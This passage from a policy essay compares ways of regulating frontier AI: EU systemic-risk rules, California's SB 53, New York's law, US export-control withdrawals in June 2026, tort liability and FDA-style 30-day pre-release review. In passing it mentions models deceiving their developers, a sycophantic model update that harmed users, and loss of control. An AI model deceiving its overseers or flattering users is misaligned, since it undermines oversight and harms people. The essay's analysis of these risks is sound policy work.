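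The EU law is the most demanding. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves, and normally to send the AI Office their reasoning by the time they release the model. They do not need the Office's approval, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

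SB 53 gives a company's own framework some legal force, because the company can be fined for breaking it. This could also encourage companies to promise less. The law defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, although a separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that materially raise the risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore have many near misses that it does not have to report.

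New York's legislature first voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later agreed on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. The New York law's main advantage over SB 53 is faster incident reporting, since California generally allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

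President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It disclaims any licensing requirement, so on paper it does not oblige a company to prove anything.

### The June 2026 interventions

The government went further in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the restrictions lasted until the start of July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in all but name (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

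The public doesn't know how much evidence of danger the government required in either case. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Companies therefore can't tell in advance what would satisfy the government. They would also struggle to challenge a decision in court, because the main US export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review.

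The withdrawal may still have been reasonable. At a loss ratio of 100, a probability of danger just above 1% would justify holding a hosted model back for a few weeks, and officials may have had secret evidence. But a government with no evidence could have issued the same order. A published standard would let a court, or at least a congressional committee with access to that evidence, tell the two cases apart.

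### The case for liability

Courts can regulate AI companies without requiring approval before a release. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times covered the suit in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the case goes to trial, the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in late May may matter a great deal, because they bear on what the company could have foreseen.

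The economist Steven Shavell set out the general argument in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability makes companies pay for harm and lets them find the cheapest way to prevent it, so it works best when they know more about their risks than a regulator does, as AI developers clearly do. Liability can also cover harms that nobody thought to list. A regulator checking models for weapons and cyber risks would have approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but a user it harmed could still sue.

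Shavell also pointed out that liability gives companies too little reason to be careful if they can't pay for the harm they might cause, or if victims are unlikely to sue successfully. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020). Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. If one of its models helped someone start a comparable pandemic, selling the entire company would cover about 11% of the American losses. Victims would also have to prove which model the attacker had used.

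Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an incident did $10 million of damage and had a one in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion. The court would add $1 billion, the expected damage from the larger disaster. This would make companies take near misses seriously before a catastrophe. But a judge or jury would have to estimate the one in 10,000 chance, and experts can easily disagree about such estimates by a factor of 100.

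Reporting requirements cost even less and give courts and regulators better information, but on their own they leave the release decision to the developer.

### The case for approval before release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June 2026 that reporting was no longer enough. He would require qualified outsiders to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable danger. The testers could be a government agency like the FAA, or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

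The strongest reason to require approval before release is that some harm is irreversible. Compensation can't undo an epidemic, and nobody can recall downloaded weights. The requirement also binds every developer, which removes the worry that users will switch to a less careful rival.

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that rules written too early can impose pointless work while missing the real dangers. That was why Anthropic at first favoured transparency rules, and supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025. He thinks the risks have since become definite enough to regulate, and cites the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. His argument is convincing for cyberattacks, but less so for biological weapons and loss of control, which he described as risks that might follow. Kapoor and Narayanan, whose essay came out the month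 before, would demand more justification for restrictions based on harm that has not yet happened.

Others worry about who will write the rules. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1, but told the Science Media Centre that companies might capture regulation for their own benefit. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wants governments to lead, and thinks companies' talk of slowing down has changed little. Large companies can afford expensive tests more easily than new competitors can, so a large company that proposes mandatory testing has a commercial interest in it. The proposal may still be sound, but that interest is a reason to have someone else set the threshold. Amodei himself asks for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the secrecy of the June interventions shows that they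 are needed.

A rule about release would also not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. Amodei's November proposals would partly fix this, since they include risk assessments of internal training runs and independent evaluators inside the companies. He also discusses slowing development, either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research or by blocking new training and deployment until matching safeguards exist. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for building the safeguards.

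Speed is the most serious practical objection to pre-release review. Amodei says a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of each other. A review that long would amount to a ban. Even a 30-day review would take up a large part of a model's time as the company's best product.

Drug regulation has a faster procedure that may suit AI better. Before a company first gives a new drug to people in the United States, it must send its evidence to the FDA and wait 30 days. It can then begin the trial unless the FDA objects, and the FDA must give reasons for any objection. This means the FDA can't delay a trial just by failing to answer. A similar rule for AI would limit unnecessary delay to about a month, unless officials were willing to defend a longer one.

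Under the expected-loss rule, such a review is worth a month's delay for a model that might give real help with a biological weapon, or for downloadable weights with dangerous capabilities, because the loss ratio is high and no court can repair the damage. That delay is hard to justify for every update to an ordinary chat model, since developers can reverse most faults and liability gives them a reason to do so quickly. The example developer would submit its evidence on weapons and cyberattacks for review, publish its results on everyday faults, and be liable for harm it should have foreseen.
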